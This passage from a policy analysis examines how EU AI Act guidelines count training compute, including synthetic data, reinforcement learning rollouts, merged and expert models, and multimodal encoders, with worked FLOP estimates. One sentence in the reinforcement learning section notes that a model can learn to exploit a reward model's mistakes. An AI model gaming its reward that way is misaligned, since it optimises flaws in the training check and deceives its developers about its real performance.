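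Developers also recaption images because the text next to a web picture is often a file name or an advert. They use a model to write a fuller description of every image in the collection, then train on those descriptions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that 95% of the captions used to train its image generator DALL·E 3 were synthetic.

Most of this compute goes into processing the input. A captioner with 7 billion parameters that processes 1,000 image patches and generates 100 tokens uses 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP per picture, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a billion pictures. Counting only the generated tokens would miss more than nine-tenths of this. A video clip of 32 frames, with 256 patches each, has 8,192 input tokens, while its description has perhaps 200. Describing 100 million such clips with the same model takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A 30-second sound recording, at 50 tokens per second, has 1,500 input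 tokens.

The guidelines don't address real pictures with synthetic captions. A model generates the captions to improve another model, so the compute used to generate them probably counts towards the systemic-risk threshold if the captions are private. It probably doesn't count towards the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which matters more for image generators. Generating the billion captions above would add 15% to the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train the image generator in the Commission's example.

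### Samples the developer discards

Paragraph 120 also counts private samples that the developer discards, so generating many samples and keeping only some can add a lot to the total. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and the developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on the best tenth. The rest of the training takes 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Activity | FLOP |
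|---|---|
| Other training | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Training on the selected solutions | 6 × 10^22 |
| Generating the selected solutions | 8 × 10^22 |
| Generating the discarded solutions | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Total | 1.02 × 10^25 |

Without the discarded solutions, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold.

The rule that discarded samples count is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusion for failed experiments in synthetic data generation. If a developer keeps 10 samples out of 100, all 100 count, but if it keeps none, it can treat the whole batch as a failed experiment. A developer that generates ten batches and uses only the best could therefore call the other nine failures, even though it needed them to find the best. The Commission doesn't define what counts as a single experiment.

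### Identical datasets, one of them public

Two companies could generate the same trillion tokens, select the same tenth of them and train identical models. If one published the whole dataset and the other kept it private, the first company's total would be 9.36 × 10^24 FLOP and the second's would be 1.02 × 10^25, so only the second model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The Commission exempts public data because providers may be unable to tell that it is synthetic. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, had asked in its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) whether the compute used to generate model output on the web should count towards the models trained on it. The exemption is sensible for scraped text, but a company that generated a dataset itself knows which text is synthetic and can look up how much compute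 it used.

An argument for exempting such a company anyway is that publishing a dataset lets outsiders inspect it and saves others from generating it again. Publication also gives competitors the data, which should deter some companies from using the exemption to stay below a threshold. The deterrent is weaker if the data is specific to one model or will soon be out of date.

The wording doesn't specify when the data must become public, so a company might publish it only after training has finished. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources released shortly before a project, which would limit this.

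It is also unclear whether the generation compute counts if the company publishes only the selected tenth. Paragraph 120 applies when a model "is trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible", but the synthetic data used to train this model is public. On that reading, none of the generation compute counts. However, the exemption covers only compute used to generate public data, and the discarded nine-tenths never became public. If the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate those samples counts under the general rule, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold.

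### Microsoft's objection

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked for the requirement to be dropped. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, about a month after the AI Office closed its consultation. The sender and date come from Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

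Microsoft argued that there is "no direct connection" between the compute used to generate synthetic data and the data in the final training mixture. A whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in that mixture, and Microsoft said it is technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the part that does.

The Commission kept the requirement in the final guidelines, published less than four weeks later. It doesn't mention Microsoft's objection, but under paragraph 120 the compute used to generate discarded data also counts, so developers don't have to separate it out. To estimate the total, a developer needs only the generator's size and the number of tokens it processed. A company should have these figures for data it generates itself, and the guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

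The objection is stronger when several models share a dataset. Suppose a company generates a trillion tokens and uses a different tenth for each of five models. Read literally, paragraph 120 could assign all the generation compute to every model, counting it five times. The company could instead divide the compute among the models in proportion to the tokens each used, but the Commission doesn't say whether this is acceptable. The compute behind purchased data is even harder to count, because the seller may not disclose which model generated the data or how many samples were rejected.

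In the same paper, Microsoft supported compute as an imperfect measure for the time being, partly because providers already have to track it for other purposes, such as calculating energy use. It wanted to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP. FIZ Karlsruhe argued against relying on training compute at all, citing the difficulty of attributing the compute behind data.

### Why Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable data

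Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Microsoft about synthetic data, mainly because other developers can reuse it. They also object that the compute behind a sample depends on how many others the developer rejected. If one developer picks the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, both could end up with the same text, but the second would have used ten times as much compute. Developers can still measure this compute by counting every token generated, but the total is a worse guide to capability because an inefficient filter raises it without improving the model.

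Erben and colleagues give UltraFeedback as an example of missing information. This preference-tuning dataset contains answers from 17 models, many of which are closed and come from developers that haven't disclosed their compute. Erben and colleagues also want to treat companies that generate data the same as companies that buy it, and excluding the generation compute for both does this.

The Commission could hardly have adopted their recommendation in full, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation and the guidelines can't override the Act. The exemption for public data partly follows their reasoning, since anyone can reuse public data.

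### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new training data as its parameters change. A common method for reasoning models compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If answer i has the score r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives the 4 correct ones a score of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took as much compute.

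Programs can check maths answers and run tests on code with very little floating-point arithmetic. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.82. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every rollout. Developers often also run a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the trained model for drifting too far from it, since a model can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

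The table gives the compute for some typical arrangements, assuming the reward model and the frozen copy each have as many parameters as the model being trained.

| Arrangement | FLOP per token in each training pass | Share used by training passes |
|---|---|---|
| A program scores the rollouts, and each is used for four updates | 6.5P | 92% |
| A program scores the rollouts, and each is used once | 8P | 75% |
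| A reward model and a frozen copy read the rollouts, and each is used once | 12P | 50% |
| A program scores the rollouts, and one in four is used once | 14P | 43% |

A developer who enters only the trained tokens into the 6PD formula could therefore miss from 8% to more than half of the compute for this stage.

Rollouts should count towards the systemic-risk threshold under the Commission's general rule, and they also fit the description of private synthetic data in paragraph 120. By the same reasoning as for discarded samples, this includes rollouts that led to no update. The better reading is that rollouts still count if the provider publishes them, because the model generates them inside its own training loop and they contribute directly to its updates. A provider might argue, however, that publishing them makes them public synthetic data, which it could exclude.

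The guidelines leave open whether running the reward model counts, and this can decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters took 9 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning and then trains once on 1.2 trillion tokens of rollouts. Generating the rollouts and training on them takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 9.96 × 10^24. If a reward model of the same size processes all the rollouts, that adds 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25.

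Agents, models that use tools to carry out longer tasks, complicate the count further. Their rollouts include web pages, error messages and other text that the model processes but didn't generate. These tokens also take 2 FLOP per parameter, so counting only generated tokens underestimates the compute. The tools also perform floating-point operations outside the model, for example when each attempt at a task involves training a small neural network. None of the rules explicitly covers the tools' computation.

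### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case for counting the compute used to generate training data. Its network took a board position as input and estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program explored possible continuations, running the network on new positions. The search produced better move suggestions than the network alone, and the network learned to imitate them. The next search used the improved network.

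According to Erben and colleagues' figures, searching for one move took 540 times as much compute as training on it. DeepMind's published settings account for most of this ratio. The program ran about 1,600 simulations per move, each taking roughly one forward pass, and a training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the expected ratio is about 1,600 ÷ 3, or 533.

Erben and colleagues count the search because it depended on the network's current state, and they apply the same reasoning to language models. If a user runs a model many times and picks the best answer, that computation doesn't count toward the training total, but it does if the developer uses the same procedure as part of training.

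Reinforcement learning on language models usually spends a much smaller share of its compute on generation than AlphaGo Zero did. When a developer trains on each rollout once, generation takes a third as much compute as training. To match AlphaGo Zero's ratio, the developer would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for every token it trains on.

### Tülu 405B

The preference tuning of Tülu 405B also uses generated answers, but Erben and colleagues leave out most of the generation. The developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

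L = −log σ(β × [log(p_w ÷ q_w) − log(p_l ÷ q_l)]).

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities the model in training gives to the better and the worse answer, and q_w and q_l are the probabilities the frozen reference copy gives them. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far training moves the model from the copy. The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the better answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the worse one's by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

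Erben and colleagues decide which compute to count by whether another developer could use the results. They exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and finished pairs, because these could train other models. They count the training passes and the calculation of the frozen copy's probabilities, which are useful only for this model. The counted compute was only about 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

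The paper cites a rise in the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. It calls this improvement marginal, but warns that methods like DPO can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. Under the paper's 20% rule, a developer could normally leave this stage out of its detailed records.

Erben and colleagues class the answers as reusable, which is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero. The reference model wrote some of the answers, so they depended on the model's state at the start of preference tuning, which is a reason to count them under the study's second question. Erben and colleagues presumably treat the two cases differently because the model wrote its answers once, before preference tuning began, while AlphaGo Zero kept generating new games as it improved. A developer who pauses every few days to generate new answers would fall between these two cases.

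For Tülu, the choice makes no practical difference. Even if the developers had used a model of the same size to generate ten times as many tokens as they trained on, the generation would have taken only about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

The amounts are much larger for reasoning models. Erben and colleagues' figure of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1 comes from an outside estimate. DeepSeek published its own numbers in September 2025 with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It reported that turning its base model, V3, into R1 took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, so the later work used about 5% of the combined total.

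The share of operations was probably lower still, because chips use less of their computing capacity when they generate text. About 101,000 of the 147,000 hours went into R1-Zero, a separate model that helped produce training examples for R1. If R1-Zero counts as a parent model, the Commission's exclusion would remove its training from R1's total, leaving less than 2% of the combined hours.

Other developers have since reported larger shares. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that its budget for post-training V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it used an order of magnitude more training compute for the reinforcement learning behind its o3 model than before. In July 2025, xAI said it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in February 2026 that post-training its Composer 1.5 model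 took more compute than pre-training the base model.

These are the companies' own statements, and the last three gave no count of operations. It isn't clear whether all the statements include rollouts, or whether they compare operations, chip-hours or money. They do suggest that R1 is a poor guide to newer models, and that some of those models no longer fit the AI Office's April 2025 expectation that pre-training would remain the vast majority of the total.

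Leaving rollout generation out of the compute count has a larger effect as reinforcement learning's share of total compute grows. If reinforcement learning takes 5% of a model's total compute and the developer trains on each rollout once, generating the rollouts accounts for about 1% of the total. If reinforcement learning takes 50%, generation accounts for 12.5% of the total, or 29% if the developer trains on only one rollout in four.

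## Reused weights and models for several modalities

Developers rarely train every part of a model from random parameters. They continue training an earlier model, average the weights of several versions, or attach an image encoder that another company trained. The last training run may then use little compute, even though the finished model builds on much larger earlier runs. Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, when a provider combines existing weights or builds them into a new model, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative amount. The Commission makes no exception for weights that anyone can download, whereas Casper and colleagues would exempt them.

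### Continuing, averaging and merging

Fine-tuning is the simplest case, because its compute is added to the compute used to train the base model. A base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the systemic-risk threshold after another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning. The same applies when a developer starts a new run from existing weights, perhaps after adding layers. The earlier run counts in full, even if the new training overwrites most of its results.

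Averaging the last few checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved partway through a run) can improve a model and takes only a few operations per parameter. Suppose a developer averages five checkpoints, saved after 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding those figures gives 4 × 10^25, but each checkpoint already includes the training before it, so the chips performed only 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the compute that each checkpoint adds. The Commission doesn't mention double counting, but its wording, "the training compute used to train the combined model weights", most naturally covers each operation once.

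*Merging separate models.* A developer can also fine-tune copies of a base model on different data, such as code and mathematics, and average their weights. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add the compute used to fine-tune each copy. If the base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three copies took another 10^24, the merged model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, although each copy's total of 9 × 10^24 is below it. Paragraph 121 gives the same result if the base counts once.

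Such totals probably overstate what a merged model can do. Erben and colleagues note that merging brings diminishing returns on compute, and they worry that thresholds could discourage a useful technique. A copy also adds the same compute to the total whether it makes up half of the average or a twentieth. The compute used for a discarded experiment normally isn't counted, but all of it counts once the developer merges the experiment's weights into the released model.

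### Ten models in one

In a mixture-of-experts model, some blocks in each layer exist in several versions, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can make a mixture-of-experts model from a dense model, in which every parameter processes every token, by copying those blocks and continuing to train until the copies differ.

For example, training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If two-thirds of its parameters are in the blocks that are copied to make experts, a version with eight experts has about 57 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active when each token uses two experts. Training this version on another trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP. The total is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, because the compute of the original run is counted once even though the blocks are copied eight times.

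The experts can also come from different models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They recommend counting the largest single figure, 10^25, rather than the sum, 10^26, because the combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. Under paragraph 121, the total would be 10^26, except that any training the models share would count only once. If all ten started from one base that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 8 × 10^24 + 10 × (2 × 10^24), or 2.8 × 10^25.

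The study's answer is hard to reconcile with its rule for merging. A developer who averages ten unrelated models has to count 10^26 FLOP, while one who keeps all ten as experts counts 10^25, although the second model probably retains more of their abilities. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, for example by combining ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each into one that stays below the European threshold. They have seen no evidence of this and would reconsider if it happened.

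Adding the models' compute together seems the better default. A provider whose total overstates its model's abilities can contest the classification, but a regulator who sees only the largest figure may never learn of the other nine models. State laws in California and New York don't settle whether to add, because they count compute for "the original training run" and for modifications to "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular.

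The table compares the two European approaches.

| How the developer builds the model | European Commission, cumulative amount | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model | Old and new training added | Old and new training added |
| Starts a new run from old weights | Old and new training added | Old training counted at the largest source's figure, new training added |
| Averages checkpoints of one run | Counted once, by interpretation | Counted once |
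| Merges separately trained models | Added, with a shared base probably counted once | Added, with a shared base counted once |
| Joins models as experts | Added | Only the largest counted |
| Attaches an image or audio encoder | Added | Added |
| Routes requests between separate models | Probably not added | Not added |

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

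For example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company would have to fine-tune all the parameters on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.7% of the original compute. The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

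If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. The 70-billion-parameter model doesn't have systemic risk, so a company that fine-tuned it with 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP would exceed the fixed threshold and become a provider, although it would not if the original compute were known.

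The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. Such cases may become more common as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Cursor says that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than training its base model. If another company trained that base model, Cursor's post-training used more than three times the limit.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data used to make them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

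There seems to be a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The modified model's cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company used only 31% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the criterion, and the first company's own model stays at 8 × 10^24. The Commission doesn't address this case, though it could find the change significant because the criterion is only indicative. If the first company had done the extra training itself, all of it would clearly count, since a provider's later development belongs to the same model.

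### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) proposes looking at what a modification did to the model. The AI Act already has a test for substantial changes to high-risk systems, but it relies partly on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

Their preferred method tests both versions and gives each a capability level in four cognitive domains. The distance between the original profile C_o and the altered profile C_a is

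d = Σ_i |C_o,i − C_a,i|.

If the levels change from (3, 4, 2, 5) to (3, 5, 2, 5.5), the distance is 1.5. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so developers can't avoid a limit measured from the original model by making a series of small modifications. The one-third criterion has no clear equivalent, because the Commission doesn't say how to apply it when several parties modify a model in turn.

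The second method compares the probabilities that both versions give to each option in multiple-choice questions. It corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose every question has four options and both versions give the right answer an average probability of 0.8. Two independent models would have an expected agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3, or 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.74, κ is 0.25, so the versions are only slightly more alike than two unrelated models of equal accuracy. This method can detect narrow changes, but its results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models handle a wide range of tasks.

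Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially with little compute. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter student model by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 base model on R1's answers. Training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning took only about 0.02% as much, far below the one-third criterion, yet it made the model far better at mathematics. A test of mathematical answers would almost certainly detect this change, but a broad capability profile might not.

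Behavioural tests have practical drawbacks, though. A company can run them only after it has modified the model, and Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for either measure because they consider that a policy decision. They suggest using compute or data as a proxy that takes less work to measure, once experiments have established how well it predicts behavioural change. The Commission's one-third threshold is a proxy of this kind, but the guidelines support it with an "expectation" of significant change and cite no such experiments.

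### What frozen parts cost

Developers often attach a trained encoder to a language model through a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. They may begin training with the encoder, the language model or both frozen, which saves some compute.

Erben and colleagues use 4 FLOP per token for every frozen parameter, but this is right only when an earlier part of the model is being trained. Freezing a layer removes the half of the backward pass that computes gradients for its parameters. The other half, which computes gradients for its inputs, is still needed if an earlier part is being trained, because the gradients for that part pass through the frozen layer. The forward pass and the remaining half of the backward pass take 2 FLOP each, for a total of 4. If nothing earlier is being trained, the backward pass can stop before it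 reaches the frozen layer, leaving only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP.

When a developer trains only the connector, the language model after it uses 4 FLOP per parameter per token and the image encoder before it uses 2. If the developer also trains the language model, its figure rises to 6 and the encoder's stays at 2. Applying 4 to the encoder would double the estimate of its compute in that stage.

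Many companies fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to each layer. Nearly all the frozen parameters come after a trainable matrix, so training takes about 4P operations per token, or about two-thirds as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The modifier in the earlier example could therefore process 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the one-third limit.

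### Where 6PD fails

For a model with several parts, a developer has to calculate each part separately:

C ≈ k₁P₁D₁ + k₂P₂D₂ + … + earlier training of reused parts.

Here k is 6, 4 or 2, depending on whether the part is trained or frozen and on its position in the model. D can differ between parts. For example, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 4,096 patches. If the connector combines every four patches into one token, the encoder processes all 4,096 patches, but the language model processes only 1,024 tokens.

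The European Commission defines P in its training compute formula, 6PD, as the total number of parameters, not just the active ones, but it offers the formula only for some dense language models, not for mixtures of experts.

*Diffusion models.* To train a diffusion model to generate pictures, the developer adds a random amount of noise to a picture and has the model predict the noise. Each noised picture takes one forward and one backward pass, however many steps the finished model uses to generate a picture. If the model is a transformer, training takes about 6P FLOP per patch. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 2 billion pictures of 4,096 patches each takes 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold.

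Generating a picture in 50 steps takes 100P operations per patch, about 17 times as many as training on the patch. This matters when a developer trains on synthetic pictures or uses reinforcement learning. Older diffusion models are convolutional, so the 6PD formula doesn't apply to them. A developer can instead measure the operations in one forward pass, triple that to include the backward pass, and multiply by the number of pictures.

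An image generator also needs a text encoder to process the prompt, often a frozen language model. Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps several times as much as the image training. Under paragraph 121, this compute counts towards the cumulative amount. The Commission doesn't say whether it also counts towards the lower threshold, for which a narrower range of compute is counted.

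*Long sequences.* The share of compute that goes to attention depends on the sequence length n and the model's width d, the length of the vector it stores for each token. For a transformer of typical proportions, the training compute per token is about

6P × (1 + n ÷ 12d)

if each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. If every token attends to every other, as in most video generators, 12d becomes 6d. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072. With 5% of training on the longer texts, the average is 7%, which matches the gap between the simple and detailed estimates in the study by Erben and colleagues.

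Attention can account for most of the compute used to train a video model. A five-second clip at 16 frames per second and 1,280 by 720 pixels might have 72,000 tokens after compression. For a video generator with a width of 5,120, the true compute would be 3.3 times the 6PD estimate. A provider that relied on this estimate and reported 4 × 10^22 FLOP would actually have used 1.3 × 10^23, which is above the lower threshold.

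The Commission's condition for using 6PD wouldn't catch this. A model counts as large enough if its parameter count is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Even for a context of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is only about 11,000. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), which the Commission cites, compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width.

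### Adding up Qwen3-VL

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, released in 2025, takes in text, pictures and video and generates text. It combines a mixture-of-experts language model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active per token, and an image encoder of about 400 million parameters that started from SigLIP 2. The Qwen3-VL technical report describes a first stage of training only the connector on 67 billion tokens, followed by three stages of training the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The table is based on the assumption that half of those 2.1 trillion tokens came from pictures and video, with four patches per token.

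| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training of the language model on 36 trillion tokens | 6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) | 4.75 × 10^24 |
| Earlier training of SigLIP 2 | Estimate by Ge and colleagues | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| First stage, frozen language model | 4 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (6.7 × 10^10) | 5.9 × 10^21 |
| Later stages, language model | 6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^12) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
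| Later stages, image encoder | 6 × (4 × 10^8) × (4.2 × 10^12) | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 5.1 × 10^24 |

The frozen encoder's forward passes in the first stage add at most 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Attention could add up to about 10^24 FLOP if every training sequence filled the available length, which reached 262,144 tokens in the last stage. That would bring the total to 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The total leaves out reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, which would have to add about another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the threshold.

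The language model's earlier training makes up over 90% of the total in the table, so a provider that counted only the new multimodal training would report about 3 × 10^23. A provider that used all 235 billion parameters in 6PD would get 5.1 × 10^25 for the language model alone and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

### The methods by modality

The same methods appear in all four kinds of data, but the operations a simple count is likely to miss differ.

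| Method | Text | Images | Audio | Video | What changes in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Classifier rates pages | Model compares pictures with captions | Recogniser checks transcripts | Model scores sampled frames | Passes over rejected data; for video, the number of frames scored |
| Curriculum learning | Shorter to longer texts | Lower to higher resolution | Shorter to longer recordings | Stills to long clips | Order adds nothing, but patches and sequence lengths vary |
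| Contrastive learning | Questions and passages | Pictures and captions | Sounds and descriptions | Clips and soundtracks | Second encoder, extra views and averaged copies |
| Distillation | Teacher's probabilities or answers | Fewer denoising steps | Teacher's transcripts | Fewer denoising steps | Teacher's forward passes, several per example in diffusion |
| Synthetic data | Rewritten pages and solutions | New captions | New descriptions | New captions | Processing the input can take more than generating the output |
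| Reinforcement learning | Scored answers and tool use | Scored pictures | Scored speech | Scored clips | Rollouts, with many passes each in diffusion |
| Reuse of weights | Base, merged or expert models | Attached image or text encoder | Attached speech encoder | Image model extended to video | Earlier training, and 2 or 4 FLOP for frozen parts |

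## How well counted compute predicts capability

Compute thresholds depend on the assumption that a model trained with more operations can do more. This is broadly true of language models' ability to predict text, but much less so of their ability to do any particular task. The relationship also shifts from year to year as developers learn to get the same results with less training.

### Loss, benchmarks and single tasks

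*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets. Erben and colleagues use a plot of 231 such models as evidence for compute thresholds, because larger training runs clearly tend to reach a lower loss.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a regulator wants to know about specific abilities, such as finding security flaws in software. Erben and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Owen, report that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. This correlation is enough to forecast benchmark results, but not to reliably predict how a model will do on any one task.

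One reason is that developers train their models for different purposes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. The expected result on a benchmark is

σ(α × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply results rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula works well on most benchmarks, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that uses images. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A count of operations can't show such differences.

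### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare methods that improve different things, researchers convert each improvement into training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure its performance with the method.
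3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the second result without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems, and 60% after fine-tuning on worked solutions. If reaching 60% without the fine-tuning would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5. If the fine-tuning took 10^22 FLOP, the model's counted total rose by only 1%.

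Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The table gives this and some of their other estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, relative to original training | Compute per answer, relative to before |
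|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
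| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These figures describe older models, and Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on maths problems is also less valuable than training with 20 times the compute, because the extra training would improve almost everything the model does. Still, most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5, and usually used less than 1% of the original training compute.

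Developers also use many operations that add little capability. One way they do this is overtraining, which means giving a small model far more data than would be best for its training compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts the overtraining of leading models at up to 100 times. A larger model trained on less data would be more capable for the same number of operations, but the small one takes less compute to run. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ in capability because one developer expected more users.

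OpenAI's own models show how far compute and capability can diverge. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Yet GPT-5 took less training compute, according to Epoch AI, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The scale relates capability to compute F by

capability = k × log F + b,

where b reflects the quality of the methods and data. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, the study estimates k at about 0.168. GPT-5's lead of 0.56 is then worth a factor of e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28, in training compute. Using the lowest and highest values of k for a single Llama generation, 0.12 and 0.20, the factor is anywhere from 16 to 106. Some of this lead comes from the longer reasoning GPT-5 does when it answers, which isn't part of training at all.

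### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Researchers use similar methods to estimate how much less compute a given level of performance takes each year.

| Estimate | Scope | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | About 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading language models, excluding distilled ones | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
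| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | About 10 times (2 to 50) |

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8 months, which the table converts to a yearly rate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found a similar pace for image classification, where better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every 9 months.

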